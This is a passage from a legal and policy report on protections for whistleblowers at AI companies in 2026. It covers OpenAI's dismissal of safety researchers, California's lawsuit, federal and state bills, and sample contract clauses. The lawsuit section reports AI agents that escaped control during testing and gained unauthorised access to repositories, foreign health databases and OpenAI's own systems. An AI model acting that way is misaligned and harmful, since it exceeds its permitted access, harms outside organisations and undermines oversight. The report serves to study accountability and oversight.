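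- **Political activity.** Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code restrict employers from controlling employees' political activities. Wang's petition asked the government to act, so these sections could matter if she showed that OpenAI dismissed her for signing it.

OpenAI's own policy would hardly help with the METR conversations, because it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

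### How a court would weigh the two explanations

The researchers call OpenAI's reasons pretextual, meaning that they hide the company's real motive. The California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that claims under section 1102.5 do not require proof of pretext. The researchers would need to show only that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI could therefore lose even if the researchers broke its rules, or win even if their warnings had annoyed its managers.

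A court would probably start with the rules in force in September. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but the researchers say the company was still working them out. A written instruction not to discuss model designs with METR, or not to use Signal for work, would be strong evidence for OpenAI. Without one, the company would struggle to convince a judge that it had to dismiss someone for misjudging the limits of a new task.

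The content of the messages matters just as much. The purpose of the investigation was to tell METR how the agents behaved in July, but describing the design of an unreleased model might reveal a valuable trade secret. Anthropic also regards model architecture as sensitive and does not let its staff discuss it with METR, because it considers the risk of leaks high. Disappearing messages could leave OpenAI unable to show that Korbak or anyone else shared a secret, and the researchers unable to show that they did not.

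According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI was looking for the source of a suspected leak. This favours the company to some extent, because it is a reason to investigate that has nothing to do with internal criticism. But OpenAI may have chosen its suspects partly because they were outspoken. Its records would show how many other people knew the leaked information and whether security officers asked to see their phones too.

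A judge would also compare the three with colleagues who had made similar mistakes. If other employees had opened an executive's email by accident and received only a warning, Wang's dismissal would look suspicious. The fact that OpenAI gave Wang and Korbak different reasons proves little by itself, since different people can break different rules. It would be more damaging to OpenAI's case if the reason it gave one person had changed over time. OpenAI's reference to a breach "beyond" the letter could describe evidence it had from the beginning or a justification it found later, and dated documents from the investigation would show which.

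Each researcher would have a separate claim, so one could win even if the others lost. As with Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, the public has heard two incompatible accounts but has not seen any of the documents that could show which is correct.

### The chilling effect and access for evaluators

In their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. They also asked for clear rules on working with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

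Their evidence for a chilling effect comes from their own contact with colleagues. Some former employees publicly agreed with them. Pamela Mishkin, for instance, wrote that the dismissals would discourage dissent and undermine the work of embedded evaluators. Thezvi noticed that current staff had not commented. Frightened employees would stay silent, but so would employees who had no facts to add or whose employer had asked them not to discuss the case. An anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence.

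The risk is serious even if nobody can measure it yet. Evaluators can read logs and run tests, but they depend on staff to tell them which logs matter and what the official account leaves out. Wang said she was worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR a few weeks after METR published its findings, without explaining publicly what he did wrong. That is enough to make an employee more cautious, even one who doesn't believe the researchers' whole story.

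OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and the researchers feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to go back on that promise. On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with third-party assessors and would give details within weeks. It had also run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, and declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

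By mid-October, Anthropic had announced more detailed terms. It agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, and told its employees to share information with METR staff, apart from some categories such as model architectures. Anthropic employees can therefore tell in advance roughly what they may discuss. The arrangement would make it harder for Anthropic to claim that an ordinary conversation with METR was a breach of confidence, but METR is still not a protected recipient under California law.

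### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, and David Robinson of OpenAI also criticised AI companies publicly in 2026 after resigning. NDTV reported in September that Coxon left before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, according to KJZZ, and his resignation attracted lawmakers' attention.

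A resignation followed by public criticism is not a protected report under either California section. An employee who leaves by choice also has no dismissal to challenge, unless her employer made conditions so intolerable that she had to resign. If Coxon or Robinson also took information to a government agency, the law could protect that report, whatever they said in public.

Public criticism of this kind can draw more attention than a confidential complaint, and a general warning about the direction of AI carries little legal risk for someone who reveals no secrets and has not signed a non-disparagement clause. But such a warning is usually of little use to an investigator, because it does not identify specific records, such as the logs of a particular test, that a regulator could request from the company. The two resignations are therefore evidence of how worried some insiders were, but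 they do not show whether the reporting channels at either company worked.

### California's lawsuit of 16 November

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A coalition of 15 states had already demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

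The first page of the complaint cites two California statutes, neither of them SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second, the public nuisance law, covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

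These laws let the state avoid arguments over SB 53's high threshold for harm. They could also help employees who report. If a court agreed that OpenAI's misleading statements about testing were a fraudulent business practice, an employee at any Californian AI company who knew that a public claim about safety was false could report it as a violation of law, without having to estimate how many people might die.

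The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The order and the surrender of profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

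#### The "more than 80" incidents

In the complaint, the state says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody outside the company. Bonta's statement, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, could give the impression of 80 similar attacks, because he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

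The incidents that the state does describe are serious. They include unauthorised access to software repositories, websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. In one, agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Outsiders had no obvious way to discover this incident, so the public would have relied on the company or an employee to disclose it.

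The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. On 16 September OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". No court had tested either side's claims when the state sued.

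#### What the state alleges about employees

California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint opens by alleging that the company's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. It also quotes a public warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the near future.

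The allegation about discouraging employees is unproven. The lawsuit is not a retaliation case, because neither of its two claims depends on why OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and a win for the state would not restore their jobs. But if the court lets the allegation go forward, the state could demand internal documents about how OpenAI treated staff who raised concerns. Those documents might reveal more about the dismissals than either side has so far.

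The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it. An OpenAI employee who knows the details of an undisclosed incident can respond with stronger legal protection than a year earlier, partly because she can cite the state's complaint as grounds for believing that the company broke the law.

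## Bills in Congress and laws in New York and Illinois, to December 2026

An OpenAI employee who responds to the California attorney general's request for information must rely mainly on state law for protection, because Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers. The leading proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the employee's existing protection by overriding state laws on AI incidents.

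### What S. 1792 would let people report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to punish people for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire AI technology at or near the state of the art. The bill would therefore protect an engineer who reported that her company guards its model weights badly, even if no one had tried to steal them. The memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner shared with some of OpenAI's board members concerned this kind of vulnerability, and California law gave him only an uncertain claim.

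An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief is enough, even if the employee is wrong. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard to protect government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. The danger from a model that could disable one hospital's equipment might qualify, though it would probably fall below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

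They describe the bill as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger, but its wording is slightly narrower, because the employer must also have failed to respond appropriately. Suppose a safety researcher gets alarming results about a virus. If the launch team has read them and accepted the risk, she can argue that its response was inadequate. If she calls a federal agency before anyone else at the company has seen them, her employer could say that it had not yet failed to respond. Congress could close this gap by protecting reports of the danger itself.

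Because the bill refers to federal law, a violation of state law is not in itself an AI violation. A salesperson who learns that her company has concealed an injury in breach of SB 53, a state law, would have to argue that the company had also failed to respond to a substantial danger.

### Who could report, and to whom

S. 1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would protect the self-employed biologist whom SB 53 leaves out. It defines an employer as almost any business that pays someone for work, which could include a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as frontier developers. Employees of an outside testing firm would have protection against their own employer, but they probably could not stop an AI company from dropping the firm, because the company pays the firm and not its employees.

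A person could take her report to:

- the US attorney general or the appropriate regulatory official;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency, which the bill does not limit to federal bodies;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- her supervisor, or someone else at the company whom she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem.

She would not have to tell her employer first. The list clearly includes members of Congress, whom SB 53 may not cover. But it does not include journalists or private evaluators, so the bill would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

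The bill protects only "lawful" acts, and employers might also exploit that limit. If an engineer gave a senator confidential test results about a danger that broke no law, her company could claim that she had unlawfully disclosed a trade secret. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. She could answer that the bill counts the company's failure to respond as a violation, but she would not need that argument if the bill gave her explicit immunity.

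### From the Labor Department to court

A person who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under a procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers. She and her employer would have to prove the same things, to the same standards, as in a California lawsuit. After a preliminary investigation, the department could order the employer to reinstate her, and the employer's objections would not suspend that order. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not delayed it in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

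Under S. 1792, an employee would have only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, because the bill uses the airline procedure and does not set a different deadline. She could not sue without complaining first, so an engineer who waited a year would probably lose her claim under the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year period for filing a claim, but that period applies to the lawsuit, which the employee must also bring within three years of learning the relevant facts.

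If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. It is unclear whether lost equity would count as pay. An engineer who forfeited $1.25 million in unvested shares would receive $2.5 million if the shares counted as pay, but perhaps only $1.25 million if a court treated them as an ordinary loss.

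Under S. 1792, no contract or company policy could waive or alter these rights. The bill would also override agreements that force a person into arbitration or mediation before she can use its remedies, whereas SB 53 allows companies to require arbitration. S. 1792 would make such terms unenforceable but would not penalise a company for putting them in a contract, where they could still deter an employee who had not read the statute. The nuclear industry's rule, by contrast, forbids companies from including clauses that discourage reporting. S. 1792 also would not require companies to set up an anonymous channel or notify employees of their rights.

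### Should Congress offer rewards?

S. 1792 does not offer whistleblowers money for reporting. Legal 500 contrasts it with the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme. However, if an AI company defrauds the federal government, for instance by lying about a model's safety tests to win a contract, the False Claims Act may let an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

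The argument for rewards is that a large one could compensate an employee for losing her career at the few companies that build frontier models. Even double back pay might be too little, and she would receive it only after winning her case. Rewards may also help explain why employees expose a larger share of frauds in health care than in other industries.

But rewards work poorly for some AI dangers. The SEC pays whistleblowers out of penalties for breaking the law, so a similar scheme would pay nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law. It can also favour late reports over early ones, because a year-long violation may bring a larger penalty than one that an employee stopped in its first week. Companies might object that employees would bypass internal channels to claim the money. The SEC's experience gives this objection limited support, since about three-quarters of its award winners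 had first raised the matter internally.

Rewards would make most sense for concealed incidents that the law requires a company to report. The SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not meet that threshold. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a company hid an incident for 30 days and paid the maximum of $30 million, a reward on the SEC's scale of 10% to 30% would be $3 million to $9 million. When a danger involves no violation of the law, Congress would do better to guarantee that the person who reports it keeps her pay and equity.

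### The unanimous consent attempt of September 2026

The U.S. Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. More than a year later, Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, still listed this referral as the latest action. The bill did have support outside Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 organisations, which argued that insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

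In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them when Grassley introduced it.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess. Any one senator can block this quick procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about a different bill. At least one senator presumably objected, but Legal 500 does not name anyone. Days later, OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers.

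The bill was still pending on 5 November, and neither it nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. If S. 1792 does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Half of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so Democratic control need not hurt its chances.

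### Employee reports in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Act does not appear to include its own rules on retaliation, so employees have to rely on section 740, the state's general whistleblower law.

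The two laws work together. Suppose an engineer in New York knows that her company confirmed a reportable incident on Monday and had told nobody by Friday. From January she can report this as a violation of the RAISE Act, and section 740 will protect her if she reasonably believes the company had a duty to report the incident. She will not have to show how dangerous the incident was to the public. In most cases she must still try to tell a supervisor before she goes to a public body.

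Illinois passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in the spring of 2026. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a measure to make the largest models more transparent and accountable. Any employee protections in SB 315 would add to those in the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which covers all industries. Since January 2025, that act has also covered substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality.

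Illinois requires only a good-faith belief, so it may protect a new safety tester who sincerely mistakes a faulty test result for evidence of a serious danger. She can report to a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member. The Illinois Act generally excludes people who are genuinely self-employed, so a biologist on a three-month contract would be better protected in New York.

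### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, came from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026. It included protections for employee whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The two representatives then split the draft into 11 bills to suit the committees that would consider them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

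The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, carried over the rules on catastrophic risk but apparently not the employee protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists none. Obernolte has supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he may have left the protections out because another committee handles employment law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Department of Commerce. It defines an incident more broadly than California's SB 53, including any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is injured. If a model broke out of its test network and into a real business, the developer might therefore have to report it under the federal bill, though probably not under SB 53.

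In return, section 9 would pre-empt (override) state laws that require AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to the summary, section 9 targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but would leave generally applicable laws in force.

#### Which employee protections would fall?

California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act cover every industry, so they should all survive. They also protect reports of federal violations. If a company hid an incident that the FRONTIER Act required it to report, the salesperson could report the federal violation instead of the state one. Because the federal definition of an incident is wider, she might have more to report than before.

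The bill gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. If state duties lapsed immediately, an employee who saw her company ignore its existing framework during that year might have no violation to report. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one begins.

Section 1107.1, SB 53's protection for covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, is at much greater risk. California could argue that a ban on retaliation is an employment rule, outside the subjects that section 9 reserves for the federal government. A company could reply that section 1107.1 is not a generally applicable law, because it applies only to frontier developers, and that its purpose is to expose catastrophic risks. SB 53's anonymous reporting channel looks even more vulnerable, because the law requires large developers to collect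 reports about catastrophic risk and tell their directors about them.

If section 1107.1 no longer applied, the safety researcher with the alarming virus results would be in the same position as before 2026. She would be protected if she reported a violation of the FRONTIER Act, but not if she reported a danger that the company had assessed honestly and decided to accept. Her colleagues in New York and Illinois would still be protected for reporting such a danger, because their protection comes from general law. Employees in California, where many of the people who build frontier models work, would lose the most.

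#### The November revision

In November, Trahan began reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal rules. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) dates her revised summary to 19 November and also says it would leave more protective state laws in place.

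On that approach, section 1107.1 would probably survive, since the federal bill offers employees nothing stronger. But a company could still argue over how to compare two laws when one defines an incident more widely and the other protects employees better. A sentence stating that the Act does not displace any state protection against retaliation would settle this.

#### The draft attributed to Anthropic

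A leaked proposal for a federal AI law, which critics attributed to Anthropic, raised the same problem in autumn 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly opposed the draft, said it would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. In his view, it would undo most of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. He also objected that Anthropic had made the proposal hard for its staff to challenge by promoting it privately.

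The effect on employees would depend on whether the proposal treated protection from retaliation as part of those state laws. General whistleblower statutes would probably remain, but employees could no longer rely on them when reporting a breach of a state incident-reporting duty, because that duty would no longer exist. As with the FRONTIER Act, section 1107.1 would be the protection most in doubt.

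After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the pre-emption language. According to Wiblin, the company had so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have kill switches, which shut them down. Neither change would restore a state's power to require incident reports or clearly protect section 1107.1.

### One federal rule or many state laws

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that companies should not have to follow a different law in each state. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes President Trump's call for "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The argument is somewhat persuasive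 for incident reports, because three state forms with different definitions and deadlines would distract engineers who should be containing the model after a serious escape.

A national rule could also help employees. An engineer who moves from New York to Texas may, without realising it, lose protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. S. 1792 would give her the same minimum rights in both states.

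Opponents reply that Congress may remove state protections and put little in their place. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze on state AI laws. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

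Accounts of the June draft differed on whether it would override the state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

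States do not always act when Congress fails to. A Utah bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a state House committee without dissent in early 2026, but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Residents of states without such laws therefore have an interest in a federal minimum.

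The case for a uniform national rule is much weaker for retaliation than for incident reports. A ban on punishing whistleblowers does not require a company to file anything, and a company can follow the strictest state's rule in all its offices without breaking any other state's law. Congress could create one national system for incident reports, pass S. 1792 as a minimum level of protection for employees, and let states add to it. The reasons for a single reporting form would not justify removing section 1107.1.

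The table shows the position in early December 2026. S. 1792 and the FRONTIER Act would change it only if Congress passed them.

| Law or bill | Status | Who is protected | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | In force | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| California section 1107.1, added by SB 53 | In force | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53's rules for developers | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain covered colleagues |
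| New York section 740 | In force; will cover RAISE Act violations from January 2027 | Current and former employees, contractors who have no employees | Suspected violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | In force | Employees | Suspected violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members |
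| S. 1792 | Pending | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, federal violations, failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending; under revision | Nobody specifically, according to its official summary | Relies on other laws | Relies on other laws |

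## Employment contracts at the end of 2026: what to remove and what to add

A whistleblower law does little for an employee who believes her contract prevents her from using it. People at AI companies agree to several documents between the job offer and the exit interview, and a restriction in any of them can stop a report. California already bars employers from blocking reports of illegal conduct to the authorities, and SB 53 bars frontier developers from blocking covered employees' reports of catastrophic dangers. A company can comply with both laws and still leave its staff unsure whether they may report smaller dangers or speak to foreign regulators and outside evaluators.

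The simplest remedy is to write one reporting clause, put it in the first contract an employee signs, and give it priority over every later document. The restrictive clauses below are invented but follow common wording. No court has tested the replacements, and a company's lawyers would need to adapt them.

### The offer letter and confidentiality agreement

A new employee usually signs a confidentiality agreement along with her offer letter. It might read:

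> You will not disclose non-public information about the Company to any third party without its written consent. If a government body contacts you, you will promptly notify the Legal Department.

A regulator is a third party, so the first sentence conflicts with section 1102.5 and, for covered employees, with SB 53. It also conflicts with SEC Rule 21F-17 if the information concerns a securities violation.

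The duty to notify the legal department does not forbid a report, but it reveals who is talking to the authorities. A duty to tell the company afterwards can deter an employee almost as much as a duty to ask first. OpenAI's January 2026 policy lets staff report to an authority without telling the company in advance, but does not mention notice afterwards. A better clause rules out both:

> You may report a possible violation of law, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, to any government authority or legislator in any country. You do not need our permission, and you do not have to tell us before or afterwards. You may give the authority, or your own lawyer, any confidential information that your report reasonably requires, including trade secrets. You may keep any reward. We will not punish you for a report made in good faith, even if you were mistaken, and this promise limits our right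 to dismiss you at will. This clause overrides any other agreement or policy that conflicts with it.

California law requires only part of this clause. It doesn't require protection for honest mistakes, smaller dangers or reports to foreign regulators, but including them is good practice. With this clause, an engineer in San Francisco could tell the EU's AI Office about a breach of the AI Act without breaking her contract. Companies cannot waive export controls or the rules on classified information, so those that handle such material should add an exception for it.

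The sentence about dismissal matters because at-will employment may override a promise made only in a company policy. An employee has a much better claim for breach of contract if the promise is in a signed contract and expressly limits the employer's right to dismiss her.

The company can still ask to be told about a subpoena in a private lawsuit, where it may need to keep its secrets from a competitor.

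#### The federal notice on trade secrets

The confidentiality agreement should also tell the employee about the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets when reporting suspected violations. Section 1833(b) (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers, as well as court filings made under seal. An employee who sues her employer for punishing her report may also give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, provided that she files it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order.

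Employers must include notice of this immunity in any agreement on confidential information that they have signed or updated since the law took effect on 11 May 2016. They can instead refer to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. The duty also covers agreements with contractors and consultants.

An employer that leaves out the notice cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees if it sues that employee under the federal statute, but it pays no fine. Exemplary damages punish wilful and malicious conduct and can reach twice the actual loss. A court could order an employee who maliciously disclosed a secret and caused a $3 million loss to pay up to $9 million plus fees if she had received the notice, but only $3 million if she had not.

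Fisher Phillips' *Employers Beware*, a guide by a law firm that represents employers, offers a short sample notice but warns that no court has tested it. The firm suggests attaching the whole provision to remove all risk. Few employees will read a page of statute, so a company would do best to attach it and add a plain summary:

> Federal law protects you if you disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also lets you use a trade secret in court papers filed under seal. The full text is attached.

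The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that involve no violation of law, but the reporting clause can. Disclosing a trade secret is misappropriation only if the owner has not consented, and the clause gives that consent in advance. A safety researcher who took alarming virus results to the attorney general would have her employer's written permission even if the company had broken no rule.

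### The equity plan

Equity plans can discourage reports without mentioning them:

> The Company may cancel any units, vested or unvested, if the holder breaches any agreement with the Company or acts against its interests.

A company could easily decide that a call to a regulator was against its interests. Cancelling equity because of a protected report would be illegal retaliation in California. It is less clear whether a company may cancel vested equity because a former employee criticised it in public. California forbids employers to demand a release before paying wages already due, but courts have not treated every form of equity as wages. A plain promise avoids that argument:

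> Your vested equity belongs to you. We will not cancel it, buy it back for less than its fair value or exclude you from a sale open to other holders because you raised a safety concern, criticised us or refused to sign an agreement. If we believe that you stole or unlawfully disclosed our secrets, we will ask a court to decide what you owe.

The promise about share sales covers what OpenAI left out in 2024, when it gave up its power to cancel vested units but kept its discretion over tender offers. A company may object that equity is the easiest thing to recover from an employee who has sold its secrets. It could still ask a judge to freeze her shares during a lawsuit, but it could not take them based on its accusation alone.

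Unvested equity needs separate treatment, because an employee normally forfeits it on the day she is dismissed:

> If we dismiss you within a year of a safety report and you claim retaliation within 60 days, we will hold your unvested equity until the dispute ends.

An engineer with $1.25 million in unvested shares could then still recover them if she won. No statute requires this term, although a court could make a similar temporary order under SB 53. An employee who expected to lose her job might file a weak report to qualify, but she would gain little because the shares would still lapse if her claim failed.

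### The security and device policy

AI companies have unusually good reasons to restrict copying, because a thief who obtains a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A typical policy bans copying altogether:

> Employees must not copy or forward company information outside company systems. The Company may inspect any device used for work.

Limits of this kind are often lawful. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions, dismissed a challenge to one employer's policy, according to National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* (2026). The policy restricted forwarding work documents to personal accounts and sharing company information with outsiders, but preserved employees' right to share information about wages, benefits and working conditions.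 The case concerned only labour rights, so it does not settle what an employee may copy for a safety regulator.

OpenAI's policy treats taking documents out of its systems as theft "unless protected by law". The exception is accurate, but an engineer would need a lawyer to tell her what it covers.

#### How courts treat copied documents

American courts have no single rule on employees copying company documents. They tend to ask whether the employee took only what she needed for her report and how she obtained it.

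In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against an employee who had copied almost eleven gigabytes of company files before suing over alleged fraud. The court saw some merit in excusing whistleblowers from confidentiality agreements, but thought such an exception would not cover such sweeping copying. She would have had to explain why her claim reasonably required those documents. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), a federal court in San Diego refused to rule out a similar defence for a bank's internal auditor who had taken documents and gone to regulators.

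The New Jersey Supreme Court took a more detailed approach in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), a discrimination case. The factors it listed include whether the employee came across the document in her normal work, whom she showed it to, how sensitive it was and whether she had broken a clear company policy. California courts do not have to follow that decision, but the factors are a useful guide to what a judge may consider.

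An engineer who copies the logs of the three test runs in which a model broke into a business is therefore much safer than one who downloads the whole test archive. She should not use a colleague's password to get them, because Section 1833(b) does not excuse unlawful access, even when the report qualifies for immunity.

#### Protecting weights and dangerous details

The policy can turn these distinctions into instructions:

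> Keep company information on company systems. If you need evidence for a report to an authority or your lawyer, you may copy documents that you can already access for your work. Copy only what you need for the report, and store it securely. Do not copy model weights, passwords, working attack code or instructions for making a weapon. Tell the authority what this material is and where we keep it, so that the authority can demand it from us. If the authority asks you for dangerous technical details, you may provide them by a secure method that it chooses. We will not search your devices or accounts to find out whether you contacted an authority or a lawyer.

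The ban on copying weights should rarely obstruct a report, because an employee can disclose that a model helped testers make a virus more dangerous without handing over the model. Dangerous test results are harder to restrict, because the details may be the only proof. A complete ban on sharing those details might unlawfully prevent a protected disclosure, so the clause controls how the employee sends them.

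An attorney general takes time to obtain documents, and someone at the company could delete them in the meantime. A company can reduce this risk, and the temptation for staff to copy files themselves, by letting staff ask an outside law firm to preserve a record without identifying themselves to their managers. Written instructions should require the firm to keep the record for a fixed period, such as two years, even if executives ask the firm to delete it.

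The promise not to search for evidence that employees contacted an authority goes further than California's limits on requests for personal messages. A company could still investigate a suspected theft of model weights, but it could not use the investigation to look for whistleblowers.

### The contractor agreement

Contractors often have the least protection and the broadest restrictions:

> The Contractor will raise concerns only with its designated Company contact. The Company may end this agreement at any time and for any reason.

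If the contact is the manager who decided not to record an incident, the contractor has nobody else to tell. The clause also appears to forbid reports to a regulator. California leaves most self-employed contractors unprotected, unlike New York and the EU. A company that uses one contract worldwide would do well to follow the broader rules:

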